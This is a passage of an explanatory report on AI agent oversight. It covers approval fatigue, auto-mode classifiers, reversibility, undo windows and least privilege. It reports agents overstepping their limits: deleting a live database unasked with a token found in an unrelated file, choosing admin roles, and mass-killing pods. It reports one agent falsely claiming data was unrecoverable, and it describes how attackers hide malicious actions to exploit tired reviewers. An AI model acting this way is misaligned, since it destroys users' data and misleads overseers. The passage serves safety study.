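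The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a classifier rather than a person checks each command, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Dividing one by the catch rate gives the average number of dangerous requests it takes to produce one catch:

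| Reviewer | Catch rate | Dangerous requests per catch |
|---|---|---|
| Testers early in a session | about 17% | about 6 |
| All testers | 13.6% | about 7 |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | about 20 |
| Classifier | 89% | about 1.1 |

The division assumes that each request has an independent chance of being caught. If the same misunderstanding caused them all, a person who misses the first will probably miss the others, and the run of misses can be much longer.

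In the storage deployment that asks before each deletion, the reviewer gets past the fiftieth prompt within the first hour of a 200-hour job. If 12 of the 12,000 proposals are wrong and the reviewer catches 5% of wrong proposals, the reviewer would catch 0.6 on average, with about a 54% chance of catching none. Having one step between reviews, the lowest possible value for a system that acts at all, would therefore have protected the company very little. If the reviewer caught 17%, which would require frequent breaks at the least, the average would rise to about two.

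The testers' low scores fit other researchers' findings. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent that went beyond what they had asked for. Salerno and colleagues report that a person had explicitly approved most of the excess actions when the agent requested them. People who wrote their own rules in advance blocked even less than those asked to approve each action.

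Careful developers also approve agent actions without close review. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of agent action this way. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was 61%, not significantly lower than among the others. Developers who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%, against 43% of those who had not), even after adjustment for how often and how long they had used agents. The survey relies on self-reports, so it can't measure what share of bad actions reviewers catch, but it suggests that warning people about the danger won't do much to raise that share.

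What the reviewer sees seems to matter more. Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of changes) less often approved destructive commands or access to secrets without reviewing them closely. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most approval prompts in commercial products show only a single line of raw command. Plans and previews of changes give the reviewer much more information.

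Anthropic found that Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. People also reject safe plans because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous ones. Still, it indicates that people read plans and have opinions about them. A user who approves one plan instead of forty commands lets the agent take forty times as many actions between reviews, but may catch more problems. However, the agent can depart from the plan after the user approves it. About half of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said they had intervened because an agent changed more than they had requested.

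### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic also compared real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

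The company was testing its own product, and it published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default for most subscribers. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, which probably made them quicker to approve. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous and the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made the commands easier to catch. The drop from 17% to 5% may partly reflect which testers reached a fiftieth prompt, since they may have been the ones who clicked fast from the start.

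The data on flagged sessions have different weaknesses. Users chose their own mode, and those who keep manual approval may do so because their work is riskier. A model graded the sessions, and the percentages are shares of flagged sessions rather than all sessions. If the pipeline flags harmless sessions more readily in auto mode than under manual approval, the 2.4% for auto mode will be misleadingly low.

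The 89% also depends on which commands are involved. Anthropic reports that an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that staff examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had approved. For instance, a request to "clean up" code doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. Independent researchers have also found harmful commands that auto mode let through, including the deployment tool example in *Shall We Approve?*.

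Even with generous allowance for all this, the gap between the testers' 13.6% and the classifier's 89% is too large to dismiss. In Anthropic's counts, the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. Using both checks would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, or 89.6%, so adding a person clicking through prompts to the classifier would have made almost no difference.

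Auto mode shows a limit of using the number of steps between human reviews as a measure of risk. No person examines the actions its classifier allows, so that number goes up, yet fewer harmful commands got through in the test. An automated check is best counted separately because it lowers the rate of harmful actions before any reviewer sees them, much as a better model would. The review interval still matters because someone has to discover what the classifier misses. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

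### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

The tester study covers single sessions. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed reviewers for about seven months, using records of *pull requests* that AI agents had submitted on GitHub, where most open-source software is developed. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code that is held until a person accepts it, so this is approval before action, but of a batch of work instead of a single command.

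The researchers took 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such requests, and split each person's reviews into an early half and a late half. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the early half to 36.8% in the late half. The rise was larger between the first and last tenth of people's reviews, from 27.9% to 42.4%. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments per review and 28% fewer words.

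Yu and colleagues consider three explanations:

- *Justified trust.* Reviewers learn that the agents' code is mostly sound and sensibly lower their guard.
- *Workload.* Requests pile up, and the pressure of the backlog ends in approval.
- *Habituation.* After many good experiences, reviewers approve by reflex.

The researchers ruled out some simpler explanations. The requests did not get smaller over time, and reviewers had not just become more lenient in general, since approval of human-written code in the same projects fell while approval of the agents' code rose. The researchers favour habituation because the people whose approval rate rose most were also those whose commenting fell most. They argue that if reviewers had come to trust the agents for good reason, they would have approved more but looked just as hard.

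That inference is weak. Reviewers have to explain the changes they want but can approve without comment, so if the code improved, approvals would rise and comments would fall even if reviewers were just as attentive. The code may well have improved, since the agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measure of its quality over time. The median time from submission to review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but they attribute this to requests waiting in a queue, so it doesn't settle whether attention declined.

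The study shows that approval of agents' work rises with a reviewer's experience, but it can't show that the share of errors caught falls. Measuring that share would require planting errors, as in Anthropic's test, or counting the faults found later.

### When more review catches less

If a reviewer's attention runs out, sending them more requests not only takes more of their time but also lowers the share of harmful actions they catch. In Turan's simulation, a "guard" program scores the risk of each action an agent proposes, lets the low-scoring ones through and sends the rest to a person. The reviewer catches every harmful action up to a certain number of reviews, after which the catch rate drops by two percentage points with each further review, to a floor of 20%. A reviewer who starts to tire after 25 reviews has a catch rate of 50% at the fiftieth review and 20% from the sixty-fifth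 onwards.

Harmful actions can then get through in two ways. When the guard sends too little, it waves some of them through itself. When it sends too much, they reach a reviewer who is too tired to notice. Somewhere in between lies the best setting. Turan ran the model on 125 actions, deliberately weighted towards hard cases:

| Reviews before fatigue sets in | Best share of actions to send | Harmful actions that get through at that share | Harmful actions that get through if the person reviews everything |
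|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

As Turan states, the 64% and 72% come from an assumed fatigue curve, not from observing people. A model in which a break restored the reviewer's attention would produce different numbers. Turan's reviewer also starts out perfect and never catches less than 20%, whereas Anthropic's testers caught about 17% when they were fresh.

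The argument still holds with Anthropic's rates, but only if the requests chosen for review include enough of the harmful ones. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests in a session, ten of them harmful and evenly spread. The person catches 17% of the harmful requests among the first 50 they review and 5% after that. If they review all 200, they catch 0.8 harmful requests on average (2.5 × 0.17 + 7.5 × 0.05). If a filter picks out 50 requests that include eight of the harmful ones, the person catches 1.36 on average while reviewing a quarter as many requests. But if the filter finds only four of the ten, the average drops to 0.68, which is worse than reviewing everything. In this example, reviewing fewer requests catches more harmful ones only if the filter finds about half of them or more.

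An attacker can exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when the guard sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions gave the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. When the guard sent 26%, the attacker's success rate stayed at zero until there were about 100 harmless actions.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

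Fatigue passes after a rest. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe a slower and more worrying decline, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To catch an agent's errors, a person needs expertise in the task, a sense of what the agent is doing and the habit of questioning it.
2. People keep these abilities by using them.
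3. An agent that mostly works well leaves its overseer few occasions to do so.
4. The longer people oversee agents, therefore, the less able they become to step in, and they are least prepared for the rare, serious failures that were the reason for having an overseer.

The idea goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose the skills and awareness they need when it fails. She called this an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues add a feedback loop. Developers train language models partly on people's approval, so if tired people approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, training will produce more such plans, which are harder to scrutinise.

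The paper argues that people's success in learning to judge search results does not show that they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns something for its user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks its user to authorise actions across a plan already in motion. It also argues that better explanations and logs will not solve the problem, because reading them requires the same fading attention, and explanations can also create misplaced trust.

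Much of the evidence for the third and fourth steps comes from research in other areas, such as chatbots and essay-writing, and from developers' accounts of their own boredom. The tester study measured decline only within a session, so it doesn't show what happens over months or years. Loss of skill among people who oversee agents is plausible and has good precedents in older kinds of automation, but nobody seems to have measured it directly.

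Anthropic had taken a more hopeful view in February. It argued that effective oversight does not require people to approve every action, only "being in a position to intervene when it matters", and that rules requiring such approval would create friction without necessarily making anything safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But its claim about approving every action is consistent with the tester study, Turan's model and even the work of Mitchell and colleagues, whose remedies include reserving people's attention for decisions that need it and showing them related actions in one batch.

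The main disagreement is about whether people who stop approving individual actions will still be able to intervene, since they must first notice a problem. People who miss six in seven dangerous commands when a prompt shows the command and asks about it are unlikely to catch more of them in a log. They may be better at noticing that a whole task is going wrong, which seems to be the reason for most interruptions. If so, it would make sense to have an automated check review individual commands, and to leave plans and the few actions that nobody can undo to a person who isn't worn out from approving everything else.

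To measure how well reviewers catch mistakes, Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output, then offering breaks, rotation or retraining to people who miss them. The storage company could mix a hundred decoys into the 12,000 proposals, using empty volumes labeled to look like archives in regular use. A reviewer with a 17% catch rate would flag about 17 decoys and one with a 5% rate about five, a large enough difference to detect. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are also a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could use for other purposes.

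## Reversibility of effects

If a reviewer misses a wrong deletion, the storage company can still undo it within the recovery window. But people use "reversible" in different senses, and an action can be reversible in only some of them.

### Three definitions

- *Return*: the world can get back to the state it was in before the action.
- *Undo*: somebody can reverse the effect at an acceptable cost before the recovery window closes.
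- *Restoration*: the people affected end up no worse off than if the action had never happened.

Return comes from research on planning. In classical planning, where a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, an action is reversible if some later sequence restores the initial state, as *POLAR* (2026) recounts. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, turned this yes-or-no test into a quantity. They wanted an agent that carries a box across a room to avoid breaking vases on the way, without anybody having to list everything it must not break. Their agent therefore pays a penalty for putting possible states of the world out of reach:

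1. For any two states x and y, the reachability R(x; y) measures how easily the agent could get from x to y if it tried. It is the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps needed and γ is a number above 0 and up to 1. If γ is 1, R is simply the probability of ever getting there.
2. A baseline state represents what the world would be like if the agent had done nothing.
3. For every possible state s, subtract its reachability from the current state from its reachability from the baseline, and count any gain as zero.
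4. The average over all states is the penalty:

penalty = average over all s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

Suppose a system manages three storage volumes and nobody can restore a deleted one. Each volume either exists or doesn't, so there are eight possible states, and with γ = 1 the system can reach all of them at the start. Deleting one volume puts four states out of reach, for a penalty of 4/8. Deleting all three leaves only one state reachable, for a penalty of 7/8. A cruder measure, which checks only whether the baseline is still reachable, gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases. Under that measure, a system that has already deleted one volume would incur no further penalty for deleting the others.

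An agent's behavior also depends on the baseline with which the current state is compared. When Krakovna and colleagues used the starting state as the baseline, their agent had a reason to prevent irreversible changes made by anyone else. In a small simulated restaurant, it took a dish of sushi off the conveyor belt before a hungry person could eat it. When the baseline was the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to be smashed. They settled on a baseline in which the agent skips only its latest action, and added a forecast of delayed effects.

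Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, so it penalizes deleting an empty volume as much as deleting the accounts archive. Also, no one could list all the possible states of a real company.

Engineers usually use "reversibility" to mean something closer to undo. *Revisable by Design* (2026) counts an action as irreversible if no compensation (a later action that offsets it, such as a refund) exists or the cost is prohibitive. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, likewise distinguish drafts and pending records, which are easy to roll back, from payments and final submissions.

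The definitions disagree about quite ordinary actions:

| Action | Return | Undo | Restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a file that has a backup | yes, to the last backup | yes, while the backup exists | yes, unless somebody needed the file in the meantime |
| Sending an email | no, once somebody has read it | only if the mail service delays sending | often, with a correction, but not if the email revealed a secret |
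| Leaking a password | no, because other people now know it | yes, by changing the password | yes, if nobody used it first |
| Making a bank transfer | only if the money comes back | sometimes, with the bank's or recipient's help | yes, if somebody else covers the loss |

Changing a leaked password doesn't make the old one secret again, but it stops the old one from working. A bank may be unable to reverse a transfer, but an insurer can still repay the victim in full. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, a manager at the data security company Rubrik warned that bank transfers and anything else outside a company's control are harder to undo. Reversing them usually requires someone else's cooperation.

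A company choosing its controls will find it most useful to consider whether an action can be undone, because it can measure how long the action stays reversible and pay to extend that time. Whether outsiders can be restored to their earlier position is a better guide to the harm they suffer, because they may have lost something before the company undid the action.

### Severity and permission are separate questions

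Whether an action can be reversed does not determine how serious it is. Deleting an empty volume is irreversible but trivial, while locking all of a bank's customers out of their accounts for an afternoon is serious even though access can be restored.

*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) treats harm intensity and reversibility as separate features in a test of how AI agents respond to risk. The test uses 157 records of agents at work, with variants that each change one feature. Harm intensity is how harmful the action's direct effects are. Reversibility is the extent to which anyone can restore what the action affected, and examples range from a soft-deleted file (hidden but recoverable) to confidential information exposed in public. The test also separately varies the number of people or things affected, their vulnerability, how much else depends on them and the chance to intercept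 the action.

Permission can make an agent more willing to take an action without making the action easier to undo. In one scenario, models at first held back from sharing customers' personal data with an outside party, but went ahead once the user had authorised the sharing in advance and become unavailable. Both versions involved the same data, which were equally hard to get back. A panel of language-model judges found that removing the chance to review an action before it took effect turned 45 of 86 previously safe responses unsafe across the models compared.

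Safin and Balta write that the design of the approval process determines whether a person must authorise an action, while the action itself determines whether anyone can undo it. But reversibility can also depend on the channel used for the action. In April 2026, customers of the cloud provider Railway had 48 hours to undo a deletion they made in its dashboard, but could not undo one that a program made through its API.

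### PocketOS and the missing 48 hours

PocketOS makes software that rental companies, mostly car rental operators, use for reservations and customer records. Its founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what happened on Friday 24 April:

1. A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test version of the live system.
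2. It ran into a credential that did not match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a Railway storage volume. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file.
4. It sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which held the live database.

The deletion took nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they disappeared too, and the newest backup Crane could recover was three months old. When he asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. (A model's later explanation may not describe what actually led to the action.)

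The next morning, people arrived to pick up rental cars from companies that no longer had any record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

However, Railway had other copies of the data. Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company stores "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, even those who have not set up their own backups. Railway used its copies to recover the database, and Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) that the data came back "apparently in full".

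The accounts conflict on several points:

- *The date.* Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, puts the deletion on Saturday, a day later than Crane does.
- *The backups.* Crane wrote that the deletion had destroyed them. Abdelwahab writes that it made them look unavailable in Railway's interface.
- *The speed of recovery.* Railway's chief executive told Leib that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. But Crane had publicly alerted him within ten minutes of the deletion, and more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible.
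- *The possibility of undo.* Abdelwahab writes that the API carried out deletions "with no way to undo it", in the same post that reports the recovery. The customer had no way to undo the deletion, but the provider did.

The last two conflicts arise mostly because the statements describe different parties' recoveries. Railway's engineers did the work in half an hour, but the rental companies' loss lasted more than a day, and the recovery came too late to help them on Saturday morning.

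Railway then extended the dashboard's 48-hour undo to the API and also delayed the deletion of backups. Suppose it had done so a week earlier, and the agent had still made the same mistake in one call, without review, using a token with access to the whole account. The live database would probably still have gone offline, but Crane noticed within ten minutes and could have restored the volume himself. The rental companies would have lost a few minutes of service instead of more than a day. This comparison is untested, but it is about as clean as a real incident allows, because only reversibility changes.

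### Wrong about what can be undone

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted a database without permission. The agent then wrote to him that it could not be restored. A Replit spokesperson told IT Brew that the agent had "hallucinated" this, and that Replit had reversed the damage using checkpoints, which are saved versions of the project. The company has since made the agent search Replit's documentation to give users more accurate information.

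The agent's false statement could have done more lasting harm than the deletion. A user who believes the data are gone may stop looking for a copy, start rebuilding and let the recovery window close. Railway's interface created a similar danger by making PocketOS's backups look unavailable.

### The value of waiting

Irreversibility matters most when someone expects to learn more later. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that the prospect of better information is a reason to hold back from an irreversible choice, even for someone who does not mind taking risks. The value of keeping the choice open became known as option value.

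Suppose the storage company has a batch of old volumes that costs $100 a quarter to keep. There is a 10% chance that the accounts department needs it. If it does and the batch is gone, reconstructing the data costs $1,500. The accountants will finish a review at the end of the first quarter and say whether they need the batch. The company has three options over two quarters:

- It can delete the batch permanently now, which saves $200 but risks the $1,500.
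- It can keep the batch for the first quarter and delete it afterwards if nobody needs it.
- It can delete the batch now with a quarter in which to restore it. The provider charges $20 to hold the deleted copy and $30 to restore it.

| Option | If needed (10%) | If not needed (90%) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete permanently now | −$1,300 | $200 | $50 |
| Keep, then decide | $0 | $100 | $90 |
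| Delete with a quarter to restore | $50 | $180 | $167 |

Permanent deletion has a positive expected gain, so a company that compared it only with keeping the batch for both quarters would delete it. Waiting a quarter is better by $40 because the company can use what the accountants learn. If they learned nothing, waiting would have no expected gain, because the company would face the same $1,500 risk a quarter later with only $100 left to save. It would then do better to delete the batch at once.

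Without learning, permanent deletion is worthwhile as long as the chance that somebody needs the batch is below about 13%. Learning lowers that threshold to about 7%.

The last option is best because the company saves money immediately and can still act on the accountants' answer. It also helps if removing the data is the only way to find out who needs them. Systems administrators sometimes switch off a machine that seems unused and wait for somebody to complain, which they call a scream test. If the company had permanently deleted the data, it could not restore them when somebody complained.

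### How often to ask for help

An AI agent in an unfamiliar situation often can't wait for the information it needs, and it can't learn by trial and error if an error would be permanent, but it can ask for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows mathematically when an agent can avoid catastrophe without asking all the time. The paper uses "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error or a crashed robotic vehicle.

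In one model, an agent faces a long series of situations, and in each it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe. The agent never sees these probabilities, and their product is the chance of getting through the whole series without catastrophe. The aim is for the agent to become almost as safe as the mentor as the series gets longer, while the share of situations in which it asks falls towards zero.

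In general, for any agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often, there are problems in which the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor would certainly avoid one. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, each with its own right answer, so an answer in one region gives no information about the others. The agent never asks about most regions and has to guess. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk of catastrophe, but over a long enough series these risks add up to near certainty.

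Plaut and colleagues show that an agent can achieve both under some additional assumptions:

- *Advice carries over.* What the mentor would do in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one, and any loss of safety is at most proportional to the difference between them.
- *The mentor's behaviour is learnable.* It follows a rule from a known family that is simple enough for an agent to learn in a setting where mistakes are recoverable. For some families, the situations must also vary enough that an adversary can't concentrate them on a few hard cases.
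- *The mentor always answers and is safe.* The result guarantees only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor, which means little if the mentor is careless.

The agent follows the rule that its experience so far supports. It asks the mentor at random some of the time, and whenever the situation is too different from those in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. This suggests that the storage company's system should ask about the first volume from each department or of each unfamiliar type, and about a random sample of the rest. A system that had never asked about an accounts volume would then have to ask before it deleted the archive.

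The guarantee can require many questions. In the version that Plaut and colleagues use for their main result, the agent asks at random with probability 1/T^(1/(4n+2)), where T is the number of situations in the series and n is the number of features that describe each one. In a series of a million situations, the agent asks at random 10% of the time if each situation is described by one feature and 72% of the time if it is described by ten, in addition to asking about unfamiliar situations. The researchers chose this rate to make the proof work in the worst case, and a practical system might need far fewer questions.

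Even the lower figure is 100,000 questions. The mathematics assumes that the mentor's last answer is as good as the first, but the testers in Anthropic's experiment were missing about 95% of dangerous commands after only fifty prompts. An agent should therefore save its questions for situations that are both unfamiliar and hard to reverse.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to agents that have to do useful work as well as avoid disaster. Under similar assumptions, such an agent's average performance approaches the mentor's and, as in the earlier result, it asks for help less often over time.

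### Where undo fails

An action that somebody could reverse can still be unsafe for an agent to take, because a recovery window helps only if somebody notices the damage before it closes. Crane noticed quickly because his customers' live database had vanished. If the agent had deleted something that nobody uses at weekends, a 48-hour window starting on Friday afternoon would have closed on Sunday afternoon, before anyone was back at work. The deletion of the accounts archive would be harder to notice in time. If the department opens the archive on one unpredictable day a year, there is only about an 8% chance that this day falls within thirty days of the deletion.

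The right length for an undo window depends on how long errors usually go unnoticed. Suppose people take ten days on average to notice an error, and the chance of noticing it is the same each day until they do. They would then notice about 18% of errors within a 48-hour window and about 95% within a thirty-day window.

Small reversible steps can add up to a change that is permanent in practice. In the strict sense of return, the combined change is still reversible, because if the world can get back from C to B and from B to A, it can get back from C to A. But the risk that at least one reversal fails grows with each step. If each of a hundred steps has an independent 99% chance of being undone successfully, the chance of undoing all of them is only 37%. Recovery windows also expire at different times. Suppose the storage system deletes 400 volumes a day for thirty days, and each volume can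 be recovered for thirty days after its deletion. If somebody discovers the fault on day 40, about 4,000 volumes are beyond recovery.

Some changes become permanent because people adapt to them. A company may hand its bookkeeping to an AI system one task at a time, and could take any of them back the next day. Three years later, the employees who knew how to do the work may have left or lost the skill, as Mitchell and colleagues fear will happen to people who oversee agents.

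A label that marks an action as reversible can be wrong. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) rated the reversibility of 536 tools that AI agents can use, on a five-level scale. For 481 of the tools, they could compare their draft ratings with labels derived from the tools' own descriptions. The two disagreed for 118, or about a quarter.

The register's reversibility ratings are not settled. One reviewer, working with AI assistance, approved ratings for 148 tools, and only 75 matched the register. This is partly because reversibility depends on more than the tool. In experiments with files, databases and web browsers, Waghmare and Sufi found that recovery depended on whether anyone had saved the earlier state and on what had changed since. For example, restoring yesterday's version of a price list also removes the correct changes people made this morning.

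Imperfect labels can still be useful. Waghmare and Sufi applied a guard based on their ratings to 2,158 recorded agent runs. In 29 runs, they could trace a successful attack to a specific action, and the guard would have held that action for approval in all 29. A simpler rule that distinguishes only between reading and writing would have held it in 18. The guard added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs, so it would hardly tire a reviewer.

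People also mislabel actions after the fact. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* reported that Railway had recovered PocketOS's data, but also quoted a security executive calling the deletion irreversible. Anthropic's estimate that only 0.8% of the tool calls it sampled were irreversible also depends on a model's judgement of each call.

### Agents that repair the damage

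Most undo tools restore a saved copy. Rubrik's, for example, takes snapshots of files, databases and settings and can roll back an agent's changes to them. *POLAR* describes research systems that prepare a compensating action for each step of a task and run these actions in reverse order if something fails. Both approaches work best when the damage stays inside systems the company controls. If an agent posts employees' personal details in a public chat channel, a person has to decide how to respond.

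Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, investigated whether an AI agent could make such decisions well. They first collected 1,130 judgements from people comparing pairs of recovery plans for invented accidents. The raters tended to prefer quick, narrowly targeted repairs to thorough ones that would also prevent a recurrence. However, on the 130 pairs that two people rated, agreement was only slightly better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

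The researchers then built BackBench, a set of 50 tasks on a simulated Linux desktop. Each begins after an agent has done some harm, such as exposing personal data or running malicious code, and gives the agent either 15 or 50 steps to repair it. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in three ways:

- The model worked on its own.
- It wrote ten recovery plans, and a second model chose one using a list of qualities that people had said they valued.
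- It wrote ten plans, and a small model trained on the 1,130 judgements chose one.

People compared the repairs in pairs without knowing what score either would receive, and the researchers converted their choices into ratings like those used in chess. Using the list of qualities to choose repairs raised the rating by 75 points over the model working alone. Using the trained model to choose them raised it by 120 points, which means people would prefer its choice to the repair from the model working alone about 67% of the time.

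These ratings measure which of two repairs people prefer, but the preferred repair can still leave much of the damage in place. In one BackBench task, the agent deletes a message that exposed employees' data, checks who still has access to the file and tells the relevant people what happened. That may be the best available response, but anyone who read the message still knows what it contained.

Li and colleagues also assume that something has already detected the harm. Detection took Crane ten minutes but could take the accounts department a year. Abdelwahab warns that an agent that has made a mistake tends to keep going and can make matters worse while trying to fix it. It would be safer to give the repair to a separate agent that can propose a plan but needs a person's approval to carry it out. Li and colleagues acknowledge that even with a reliable repair agent, companies that expect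 to clean up afterwards may put less effort into preventing harm.

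## Breadth of access

If the storage system has no credential for the company's backups, it can't delete them, and nobody has to notice or repair the damage. A count of connected applications captures only part of a deployment's breadth of access, because four quantities vary separately:

- *Number of systems*: how many databases, accounts or machines the deployment can reach.
- *Permission*: what it can do in each, above all whether it can only read or can also write (change, delete, send or pay).
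- *Amount at stake*: the most that anyone could lose in each system.
- *Power to expand*: whether it can widen its own access, or start further agents and pass access on to them.

The storage company could issue credentials that are broad in one respect and narrow in the others:

| Credential | Systems | Permission | Amount at stake | Power to expand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage records for the whole account | many | read | whatever a leak would cost | none |
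| The 12,000 listed volumes | one | delete | the contents of those volumes | none |
| A payment card with a $500 limit | one | pay | $500 | none |
| The account's permission settings | one | write | everything in the account | full |

The last credential looks narrow because it opens a single settings page, but a system that holds it can grant itself all the others.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a "domain" as the set of objects that a user or program can directly access, a "permission" as a particular form of access, such as reading or writing, and "propagation" as the passing on of access to another user or program.

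Breadth of access is also different from a model's generality, which is the range of tasks it can do. Knight Capital's order router could do little except split and send orders, but its access to the market let one fault spread to 154 stocks. A chatbot without tools can discuss those stocks but can't trade them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) treats one product as two different risks, depending on whether it runs in a sandbox with read-only credentials or holds credentials for live systems. Generality still has an indirect effect, since a more capable model is more likely to find and use access that nobody had considered.

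### Least privilege

The standard rule for deciding how much access to give, also from Saltzer and Schroeder, is that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (reproduced in Levchenko, 2017, *Principles*). This is mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error.

A system can damage only what it can reach, so its access sets a ceiling on the loss. This holds whether the system misreads an instruction, contains a bug, obeys an attacker or pursues a goal of its own. A company can therefore work out the worst possible loss even if it can't predict its system's mistakes.

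Restricting a system's access limits the harm it can do only if the access controls work. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in parallel gained administrator rights that nobody had given them. A company deploying a system also has to count people among the things the system can reach, because an agent that can email an accountant may persuade the accountant to make a payment that the agent's own credentials don't allow.

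Saltzer and Schroeder list two further principles that apply directly to the storage job. Under *fail-safe defaults*, a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. They favor this because mistakes in the rules then do less harm and are noticed sooner. If a list of permitted volumes leaves one out, the storage system fails to delete it and somebody soon notices, whereas if a list of forbidden volumes leaves out the accounts archive, the system deletes the archive and perhaps nobody notices for months. *Separation of privilege* requires two keys held by different parties, so that no single accident or deception is enough to gain access. The company could use one credential for deleting volumes and another, which the AI system never holds, for deleting backups.

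Safin and Balta count a new tool or data source as an increase in a system's "agency" only if it expands what the system can achieve in its task. This is a reasonable way to judge how useful the system is, but it leaves out access the task doesn't need, which is the most avoidable source of possible damage.

### Access on paper and access in practice

Least privilege assumes that people know how much access they are granting. In Claude Code, a user who is tired of approval prompts can write an allow-rule, which lets the agent run any matching command without asking. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one such rule by hand. Five per cent allowed any command. Another 43% had allowed an interpreter such as Python, which in effect lets the agent do anything the user's own account can do. Anthropic considers this essentially equivalent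 in practice to allowing any command.

Anthropic's wording is unclear about whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. The share of rule-writers who had in effect allowed everything is about 97% if the figures cover all active users, and about half if they cover only rule-writers.

An allow-rule removes the review of commands that the agent could already run with approval. It gives the agent no new credential, but it widens what the agent can do on its own. Some users surely knew this, since 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses all permission checks. But users who wanted to skip all checks could have used that mode, so many who allowed only Python probably thought they were granting less. Auto mode ignores the broadest allow-rules, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

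Agents can also choose broader access than a task needs. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, it picked a cloud role with full administrative control over the account. In another, long-running session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (bundles of programs that a computing cluster manages as units) and had queued deletions that would have torn down training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Auto mode's classifier stopped it both times. Anthropic presents these as incidents that the classifier prevented, which suggests that Claude's credentials would otherwise have allowed the commands.

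A service provider can also give a token more access than intended. Mondaq reported that PocketOS's token was meant only for managing website domains, but the provider, Railway, gave every token full permissions.

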